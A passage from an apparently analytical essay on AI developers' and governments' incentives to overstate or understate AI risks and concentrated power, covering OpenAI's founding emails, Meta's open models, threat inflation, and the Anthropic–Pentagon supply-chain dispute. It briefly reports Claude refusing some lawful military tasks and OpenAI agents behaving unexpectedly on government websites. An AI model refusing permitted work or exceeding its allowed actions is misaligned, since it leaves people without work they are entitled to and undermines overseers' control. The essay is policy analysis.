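How the companies treat their staff supports Alexander's remaining argument, that the supposed plot would be a stupid one. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that current employees speak less freely about extinction than former ones, because of cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread fear as marketing would let its most frightened employees speak while they still worked there.

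Anthropic may share the fear of AI and still want to choose when to express it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the company publicly endorsed an open letter asking for the means to slow AI development, and pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also spoken publicly, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting the chance above 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

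Coxon's testimony is more direct evidence on whether executives strategically misstate their views. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. If the warnings were a sales pitch, we would expect executives to sound alarmed in public and calm in private. This is one man's account, and he had just resigned in protest, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

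Frightening people has also been bad for business in some ways. Adam Kinzinger, a former US congressman who distrusts the companies, says the industry told people to be afraid for two years and then seemed surprised when they were. He blames executives' own predictions about AI for much of the public hostility to data centres.

But a plan being stupid is only moderate evidence that nobody is following it, since companies often adopt bad strategies. They can also take advantage of a warning they didn't plan. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the companies treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders before they went public.

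Several critics do not dispute the companies' sincerity. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks that many of these views are "very genuinely held" but that commercial interests play a large part. The interview with him appears in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, which adds that cheaper open models were by then only about four months behind the best closed American ones. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is much more hostile. It accuses people who warn about AI of wanting to install themselves as permanent gatekeepers, but grants that most of them sincerely fear AI and sincerely believe that only they are responsible enough to look after it.

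That is close to an accusation of self-serving bias, and none of Alexander's three arguments answers it. Independent experts can confirm that AI is dangerous without confirming that Anthropic or OpenAI should be in charge of it. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, seems to recognize this problem. When marketing comes up in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, she invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

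### What the pauses cost

A pause in training or release ought to be better evidence of sincerity than an essay about danger, because a company gives up little by writing an essay. A pause is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a company that did not believe its own warnings would have been less willing to pause.

In September 2026, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the company had paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI then said that it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. A developer in a close race loses time by pausing training and revenue by holding back a model, and neither step would obviously impress investors.

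But an insincere company might have done the same for the commercial reasons Sacks gives. After the attack on Hugging Face and the unexpected behaviour of OpenAI's agents on US government websites, OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also launched other models that month. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and now helps run an AI non-profit, says their idea of pacing the frontier amounts to not speeding up a lot. He thinks they exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement and could simply slow down.

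Alexander has since argued against demanding that. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks humanity's chances depend on having companies at the frontier that take alignment seriously, and those companies would no longer be there if they had stopped on their own. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on.

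Alexander's argument works only for companies that are more careful than the ones that would take their place. Bias could do the most damage when leaders judge whether their own company meets that condition, because they could easily be wrong in their own favour while sincerely fearing extinction.

The pauses are even weaker evidence of how the companies see their own power. Halting training may reduce misalignment risk, but it transfers control to nobody, and OpenAI itself decides when to resume. Holding back a release may even leave insiders with exclusive access, if employees keep using the model. Giving up some control, for example by letting outsiders help decide when training restarts, would be better evidence that developers fear their own power. Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside every frontier company would do some of this, depending on who picks the evaluators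 and what they can do.

### What Amodei says about companies like his own

Developers do sometimes name themselves as a danger. The fullest example is an essay of January 2026 by the head of Anthropic. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that people should worry about the use of AI to seize power, and probably should worry substantially more about that than about individuals or small groups who use it for destruction. He lists four possible culprits in order of severity:

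1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

He admits it is "somewhat awkward" for the chief executive of an AI company to include the last. AI companies control data centres, train the best models and know better than anyone how to use them, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so building an AI autocracy would require them to do much that is illegal or highly suspicious. But he thinks a company could, for example, use its products to brainwash its customers.

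Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can handle this, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests companies could publicly commit not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, not to manipulate public opinion through their products, and not to let any individual use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The last commitment addresses a danger close to the insider threat that Davidson and colleagues describe, and few executives have a commercial reason to bring it up.

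In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he also called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost by accident". Later in the January essay, he writes that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

So at least some developers do mention power-concentration risk and their own part in it. It is harder to say whether Amodei gives it enough weight. A disinterested judge might well agree that a state with an army and a secret police is more dangerous than a company without either. But the ranking is also convenient for Anthropic. It puts AI companies last, and the remedies for the threats above them include denying chips to China and supplying AI to democratic governments' defence and intelligence agencies. Anthropic supplies such agencies. Amodei also writes about AI companies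 in general and does not say how an outsider could tell that Anthropic in particular had become too powerful.

### How far to discount an interested speaker

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much to believe someone who benefits from being believed. The listener starts with a probability that the claim is true, called the prior, and then compares how likely the speaker would be to say it if it were true and if it were false. In symbols, if *H* is the claim and *E* is the statement,

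P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ [P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)].

In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses some grave danger. A company that profits from fear of this danger has a 90% chance of warning about it if it is real and a 60% chance if it is not. In 100 such cases, the company would give 18 warnings in the 20 cases where the danger is real and 48 in the 80 where it is not. The danger is real in 18 of those 66 cases with a warning, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate only modestly, from 20% to about 27%.

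Now suppose the claim is that the company is likely to abuse its own power, again with a prior of 20%. Admitting this is a statement against interest, because it hurts the speaker. Say the chief executive would admit it with probability 0.4 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. In 100 cases, he would make 8 true admissions and 8 false ones, so an admission raises the listener's estimate to 50%. Whether or not the claim is true, he is less likely to make this admission than the profitable warning, but it is far more informative when he does.

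| What the listener observes | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that benefits the speaker | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The same warning from someone who would give it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| A statement against interest | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% |
| The same statement when it also wins the speaker credit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 25% |
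| Silence where that statement was possible | 0.6 | 0.9 | 14% |

A profit motive can make a company's warning worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the warning evidence of safety. If the company would warn equally often whether or not the danger was real, a listener who put the danger at 20% should stay at 20%. The warning should lower that estimate only if the company were *more* likely to warn when there was no danger, and a desire for profit gives it no reason to be. Kinzinger avoids this mistake when he says that he distrusts the executives but does not think the danger is fake. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that others treat the developers' alarm either as proof that the danger is serious or as a sign of hidden commercial motives. The alarm alone doesn't justify either conclusion.

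Reassurances can be self-serving too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. His calm may help his business as much as Amodei's alarm helps Anthropic, so anyone who discounts only one man's view for self-interest is prejudging the question.

Agreement among interested parties adds less evidence than it seems to. Three independent warnings, each profitable to the person giving it, would raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 46%. But within a day, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and if all three were responding to the same incentive, their endorsements would add almost nothing. The AI Impacts survey is valuable because most of its respondents do not share that incentive, although they may share other assumptions.

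The strength of Amodei's admission as evidence depends on what he risked by making it. If he risked angering investors or losing customers, the 50% figure might be reasonable. But candour about power also helps a company maintain a reputation for caution, so an executive could offer it even if he privately thought his own company harmless. If that raised the probability of such an executive making the admission from 0.1 to 0.3, the listener's estimate would reach only 25%. A binding limit on Anthropic would be a greater sacrifice than an essay or a promise that the company could later revise.

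In the example, an executive's silence about his own power lowers the estimate to 14%, because a chief executive with nothing to admit is even more likely to stay silent than one with something to admit. Critics may instead take the silence as a sign that he is hiding something. But a listener who raises the estimate after an admission has to lower it after silence, or the estimate will rise whatever the company does.

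## The case that each actor fears a rival's power more than its own

A third view holds that developers and governments fear concentrated power mostly in a rival's hands and judge their own power far more kindly. On this view, Amodei's list of those who might use AI to seize power is typical in putting the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last. Critics who suspect the companies of regulatory capture expect them to exaggerate misalignment, because alarm about AI justifies rules that protect the companies. If fear of a rival drives the companies, they may instead play misalignment down, since taking it seriously would mean slowing down while the rival carried on.

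### Why distrust of a rival favours speed

Suppose a laboratory can either hurry or spend another year on safety. In this invented example, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 8% if the laboratory hurries and 4% if it waits, whoever finishes first. The laboratory has an 80% chance of beating its only rival if it hurries and a 50% chance if it waits. The winner may then abuse its power. The laboratory adds the risk of misalignment to the risk of abuse, using the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of one project with several.

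| The laboratory's estimates | Total risk if it hurries | Total risk if it waits | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either winner has a 5% chance of abusing power | 8% + 5% = 13% | 4% + 5% = 9% | Wait |
| Either winner has a 20% chance | 8% + 20% = 28% | 4% + 20% = 24% | Wait |
| 5% for itself, 20% for the rival | 8% + 8% = 16% | 4% + 12.5% = 16.5% | Hurry |
| 10% for itself, 20% for the rival | 8% + 12% = 20% | 4% + 15% = 19% | Wait |
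| The same, with both misalignment risks halved | 4% + 12% = 16% | 2% + 15% = 17% | Hurry |

The laboratory should wait if it fears its own power as much as its rival's, however much it fears concentrated power in general. It should hurry only if it thinks the rival is over 13 percentage points more likely to abuse power than the laboratory itself is. If it underestimates misalignment risk by half, that threshold falls to seven points.

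The rival can make the same calculation. If each laboratory thinks the other is 15 percentage points more likely to abuse power, both will hurry. At least one of them must be wrong, and we can know this without a disinterested judge. But the contradiction doesn't show which one, and the other may be entirely correct.

### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

The best-documented example is the founding of OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects founders' emails that became public as exhibits in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped start the company, or in OpenAI's blog posts. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly wouldn't stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

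A month later he described the mission as individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He also suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz govern the foundation. It would use the technology for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant where it was not obvious. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. Neither man remarked that giving five people the final say would concentrate control of a technology the mission was meant to distribute.

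OpenAI's founders feared Google mainly because of DeepMind, the laboratory it had bought in 2014, and its head, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years was probably above 10%, and that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Anyone who follows that rule will systematically overrate the danger a rival poses, though it may help a business stay alert, and the founders were using that danger to justify their own project. Days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence for this in the published emails. Readers of the emails who asked why the founders singled out Hassabis got only guesses, including that he excels at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betrayal.

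The founders also valued openness partly because it helped them recruit. In January 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever had a real safety argument that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. Still, the public heard much more about spreading the technology than about the plan to become less open.

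By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded they needed far more computing power. Sutskever's list of requirements included an "overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Sutskever listed "designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks. Musk forwarded a newspaper article about Beijing's plans for AI only after this, on 21 July. He commented that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit to "government project", with no date for the last step. The fear of China may have been sincere and even correct, but it supported a change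 the founders already wanted to make.

Then the founders had to decide who would control the new company. According to OpenAI's account, reported by The Decoder, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Musk confirmed the point about the board in an email of 13 September. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

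On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a message with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They were applying the name-swap test to their own side. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, that his stated reasons kept changing, and that they wondered how AGI connected to his political goals.

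Their remarks about themselves are the best evidence of bias in the correspondence. They wrote that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, which was why they had not pressed the question of control. They had thought that their shares were good enough, "so why worry?" By their own account, a financial stake kept them from thinking about a danger, and they noticed only as they were about to commit themselves. They had something to gain by resisting Musk, but admitting that their stake had influenced them brought no obvious benefit.

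Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the pair committed to stay. Altman, according to a summary that Musk's associate Shivon Zilis wrote two days later, had lost a lot of trust in them and found their messages inconsistent and at times childish. Neither reply addressed what the pair had written about control. A few months later, Musk judged that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and backed a proposal to attach it to Tesla, which he ran, as the only path with any hope. He was again responding to the risk of one man controlling AGI by supporting a structure that put himself at or near the top.

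The founders' emails do not play down misalignment, although this third position implies that they would. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a race to the finish. But in the same message he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and said he believed that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. Someone who believes that has a reason to keep racing, however seriously he takes misalignment. In the charter that Altman circulated that April, OpenAI made a real concession. It promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project was close to AGI, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously, though OpenAI itself would judge whether a project met those conditions.

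Two litigants chose most of these documents to hurt each other, so the documents may make the founders' motives look worse than they were. The documents are also incomplete, because the released versions contain many redactions and Altman told Musk in December 2018 that he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email. Brockman's journal also came up at trial. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* recounts that he had written in it that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

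On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk had asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring. Each side then accused the other of self-interest. Musk said that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", while OpenAI's lawyer, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

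Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending. In July the judge appointed a mediator, who will help her manage those claims if the talks fail. Musk has said he will appeal the first verdict, but he had not filed a notice of appeal as of August 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary on the case.

### Open models as a defence against other people's monopolies

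Meta, which for several years released its Llama models for anyone to download, later took up OpenAI's founding argument. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Users could run and modify the models themselves, so no supplier could cut them off or change the terms. He also thought wide deployment would let large institutions, which have more computing power, keep small malicious groups in check.

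The argument depends on a prediction about how fast AI capabilities spread. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast that breakthroughs would spread quickly through the industry, which would prevent any single actor from gaining a lasting decisive advantage. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks the interview down into its premises and identifies this prediction as one of them. It supports LeCun's conclusion that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them step by step. If he is right, openness deals with concentrated power and misalignment gives little reason to slow down, two conclusions that suited Meta.

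Zuckerberg was frank about part of Meta's interest in giving its models away. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and he complained about Apple's limits on what Meta can build for iPhones. A free model weakens companies that charge for theirs and keeps Meta from depending on one of them. Llama's licence let nearly everyone use the model freely, but the few companies large enough to threaten Meta, those whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, needed separate permission.

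None of this makes the argument wrong. Releasing a model is also stronger evidence than praising openness, because a company cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. But when Meta released its model, it kept its data centres and its billions of users, which are also sources of power.

People who argue for spreading AI are often behind in developing it. OpenAI was far behind Google in March 2016, when Brockman told *Wired* that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any bad actor in check. Meta was behind OpenAI when it argued for spreading AI in 2024. If being behind explains the argument, actors should make it less as they catch up, and there is some sign that they do. OpenAI had already warned in its charter that it would publish less of its research. In July 2025, as Meta was spending heavily to reach the front, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would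 raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

But the models also became more dangerous during those years, which would have given even a disinterested developer a reason to change its mind. One could separate the effect of danger from the effect of a developer's rank by comparing companies at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. If caution depends on danger, a developer that reaches a given level late should be about as cautious as the leader was at that level, whereas if it depends on rank, the latecomer will release what the leader withheld.

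### The case for state control

A government can reply that people like Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg should not be making these decisions at all. Voters can remove a president or a parliamentary majority, but they cannot remove Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes at Meta, and a user in Kenya or Brazil has no say in how OpenAI runs. Democratic constitutions also give people rights against the state that they do not have against a company. The First Amendment, for example, restricts American officials but does not require a developer to let anyone speak or to explain why it closed an account.

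The state has institutions that can overrule its leaders. Legislatures control budgets, compel testimony and write laws that apply to ministers as well as executives. Courts can order an agency to stop. But a company's board generally answers to investors, and OpenAI's founders could not agree in private on how to keep one of themselves from taking control. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers predict, it seems reasonable to put it under the institutions that people have built over centuries to restrain power.

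A government is also responsible for defence, and if another country attacks with AI, citizens will blame their government, not its software supplier. The supplier therefore should not decide which defences are available. Only a government can order every domestic company to slow down at once, which removes the excuse that a careful developer would lose its place to a careless one. A loose precedent is the US Congress's decision in 1946 to transfer control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, overseen by a joint congressional committee.

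This is a strong case, but much of it supports control by legislatures and courts, whereas the people most likely to run an AI project work for the executive branch. Emergency powers, classified programmes and military procurement are where legislatures see least and judges defer most. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and military officials among the likely plotters of a coup. When these officials say that the constitutional checks on them are adequate, they are judging their own power, and they deserve the same suspicion as a company's chief executive who vouches for his board.

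### How governments come to overrate foreign threats

Political scientists have studied a version of this bias, called threat inflation, for decades. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), on the selling of the Iraq War, describes its signs. Officials make claims beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, assume the worst on several unrelated questions, apply a lower standard of evidence to alarming reports than to reassuring ones, or argue in a circle. In Iraq's case, they treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had forbidden weapons and the supposed weapons as evidence of his hostility.

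The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a good test because several parties with a stake in the answer looked at much the same evidence. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles that America built in response, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence put the number of Soviet intercontinental launchers at only 10 to 25. The errors had matched the services' interests, though the Army and Navy may have been closer to the truth partly by luck, since they had a stake in low numbers.

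Some of these claims are sincere. Jack Snyder argues in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that groups which profit from expansion exaggerate foreign dangers, and that leaders can come to believe the propaganda that they or their predecessors spread. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes how sincere fear can also arise without propaganda. Leaders who know that they mean no harm assume that their rivals know it too, so they read a rival's defensive measures as hostile. They arm in response, which leads the rival to arm further.

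Governments also underrate threats. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. The research on threat inflation therefore doesn't justify assuming that a particular alarm about a rival is false.

### The race with China

The most common official argument against slowing AI development is that slowing down would help China. Trump, according to the Los Angeles Times, goes further and says people invented the talk of risks to humanity to help China. The more modest argument is reasonable, but it requires that China be close enough to overtake the United States, that China not slow down as well, and that the added harm of China leading instead of the United States outweigh the safety both sides give up.

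Each of these could be false. For instance, China might accept a mutual limit that it could verify. And if Chinese developers keep up partly by copying or stealing American work, as Musk feared in 2017, then faster American progress also speeds up China's, and better security would protect the lead more reliably than speed. Anyone who argues that America must hurry because China steals everything should explain how hurrying helps.

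Trump's version shows one of Kaufmann's signs because it goes well beyond the evidence. Amodei warns about the risks but also wants to deny China chips, which would be odd for someone in a campaign to help China. The administration also has a stake. The Los Angeles Times notes that AI has been a major driver of recent American growth, and that Trump has struck deals that tie the economy more closely to the companies' success. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, told Trump in a phone call from a conference stage that he agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Unlike in OpenAI's emails, powerful people here do play down misalignment, and they have something to lose from caution.

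In September 2026, Trump rejected limits on AI other than a leader like himself, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. This clearly fails the name-swap test, because Xi Jinping could say the same, and so could a future American president whom Trump's supporters fear. The case for state control relied on elections, courts and legislatures because they restrain a leader whether or not he is strong and smart. Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but these check the companies and not the president.

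China's government also worries about concentrated power abroad. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed an international body to share AI more widely. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, so China had much to gain from sharing. At home, however, the Communist Party does not share control. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Li's warning may still be correct, but he applied it only to foreigners, much as American officials do with their own warnings.

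The European Union shows a less obvious form of the same bias. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers and limits police use of facial recognition, but it exempts systems that member states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These are the uses of AI that would matter most to someone who wanted to seize power. The exemption has a legal reason, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, but those states wrote the treaties and negotiated the Act.

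### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a developer and a government accused each other directly. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract that July. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's lawyers, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

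Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to unrestricted access. On 4 March 2026, after talks collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. The label, which officials had mostly associated with foreign adversaries, bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The department's argument is stronger than the label suggests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that officials argued commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. They did not claim that Anthropic had secretly sabotaged the model. Claude had already refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic then built a version for national security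 work, but a later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad increased the department's doubts. A private company with no electoral mandate could, in effect, veto part of a military operation through the design of its software, which should also concern anyone who worries about the power of AI companies.

Anthropic replies that current AI systems are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. Amodei accepts that the military should make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he says the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and do not interfere with such decisions. That distinction is harder to keep in practice, because a commander who wants an autonomous weapon in a particular battle will see the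 restriction as operational. The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives the department more latitude than it seems to, because the department's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful, often in secret, and the law on AI surveillance is far from settled.

Courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the first, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which is broader and covers any person who could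 disrupt or manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions that the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk.

The court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Ngo says outsiders tend to treat safety advocates the same way, and it is a sound way to judge an actor whose intentions nobody can check. Applying it to the government would mean asking what the Pentagon could do with unrestricted Claude, not whether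 Hegseth intends to spy on Americans.

Anthropic makes nearly this point about the Secretary. In its 13 October petition for the full court to rehear the case, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also complains that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. According to Anthropic, the majority thought this harmless because a hearing would not have changed his decision. But for anyone worried about biased judgment, the fact that a hearing could not change an official's mind is a reason to require one.

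Each side describes the other's power accurately and says little about its own. Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse, and the people affected by those limits did not choose the company. The department decides which uses are lawful and which suppliers are risks. Their positions are not equally self-serving, however. Anthropic gave up military business and risked losing contractors as customers, which is evidence that it believes what it says, although it also gained a reputation for principle. The department gave up a capable model, but it also warned every other supplier, and Judge Lin's finding suggests that the warning was part of its aim.

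Anthropic's warnings have also been used against it, so a company can't count on such warnings to bring only favorable regulation. According to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case and cited the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. The argument is presumably that if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic says, a private company should not control it.

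Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government also asked the full court to deny the petition for rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. The petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably take the case, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling still stands, so for now the designation is unlawful under one statute and lawful under another.

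### Telling this position from the critics' view

AI developers discuss the danger of concentrated power openly. OpenAI's founders wrote about it repeatedly, Zuckerberg made it a selling point and Amodei devoted part of an essay to it. They all tend to find the worst danger outside their own companies. This fits the third position better than the view, which some critics suspect is true, that developers mainly hide the danger. A critic can fairly answer that warning loudly about a rival is a more effective way to understate one's own power than staying silent.

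The critics' view and the third view differ more sharply on misalignment. If the critics are right, a company that profits from alarm should always exaggerate the risk. If the third view is right, the same company might stress the risk when it asks for rules that slow everyone and discount it when it decides whether to slow down alone. Comparing different actors cannot settle this, because people at Nvidia or in the Trump administration may never have feared misalignment, even before they joined. A more informative test would ask one developer's staff to rate the risk of their own model and of an equally capable rival model from the same test results, first without the models' names and then with them.

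Published arguments are a poor substitute for evidence of private reasoning. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about extinction from AI disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. Such premises are especially open to bias, because existing evidence cannot refute a convenient forecast. But the researchers analysed only what people said, and note that people's private reasoning may differ.

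Another test is what an actor does when its rival drops out. Fear of a German atomic bomb justified the Manhattan Project. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on building one, and he left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, so their staying does not prove that the German threat had been an excuse, but the project plainly did not depend on the fear that had started it. If OpenAI's founders had mainly feared Google, they should have relaxed once several other laboratories could match it. OpenAI sped up instead, and by then it had new rivals to fear.

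An actor's response to a limit that binds both sides would show most clearly whether it honestly fears its rival more than itself. A developer with that fear should welcome the limit if it can check that the rival complies, since it would give up a power it does not intend to abuse in return for protection from one it fears. A developer that mainly wants to keep its own power would refuse, or would agree only if the limit preserved its lead. OpenAI came close to offering such a limit when it promised to stop competing with a rival and assist it, but no competitor made the same promise in return, and OpenAI kept the right to decide when its promise applied.

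## Does a stake or a position of power distort honest judgment?

Emails, court filings and essays rarely show whether a company or government believes what it says about its rivals. Experiments can better separate honest error from lying. Researchers can assign people to sides at random, so differences between the sides don't come from who chose to join them. They can also pay for accurate answers, so anyone who slants an answer to favor their side risks losing money.

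### Two sides with one case file

The best-known experiments of this kind use a Texas lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues gave the same case file to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. They randomly assigned each student the role of the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, or the driver. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, explain that the team wanted an ambiguous case because they expected more bias where each side had plenty of arguments. No witness had seen the collision itself, the driver had been drinking but may not have been impaired, and the motorcyclist may have been careless too.

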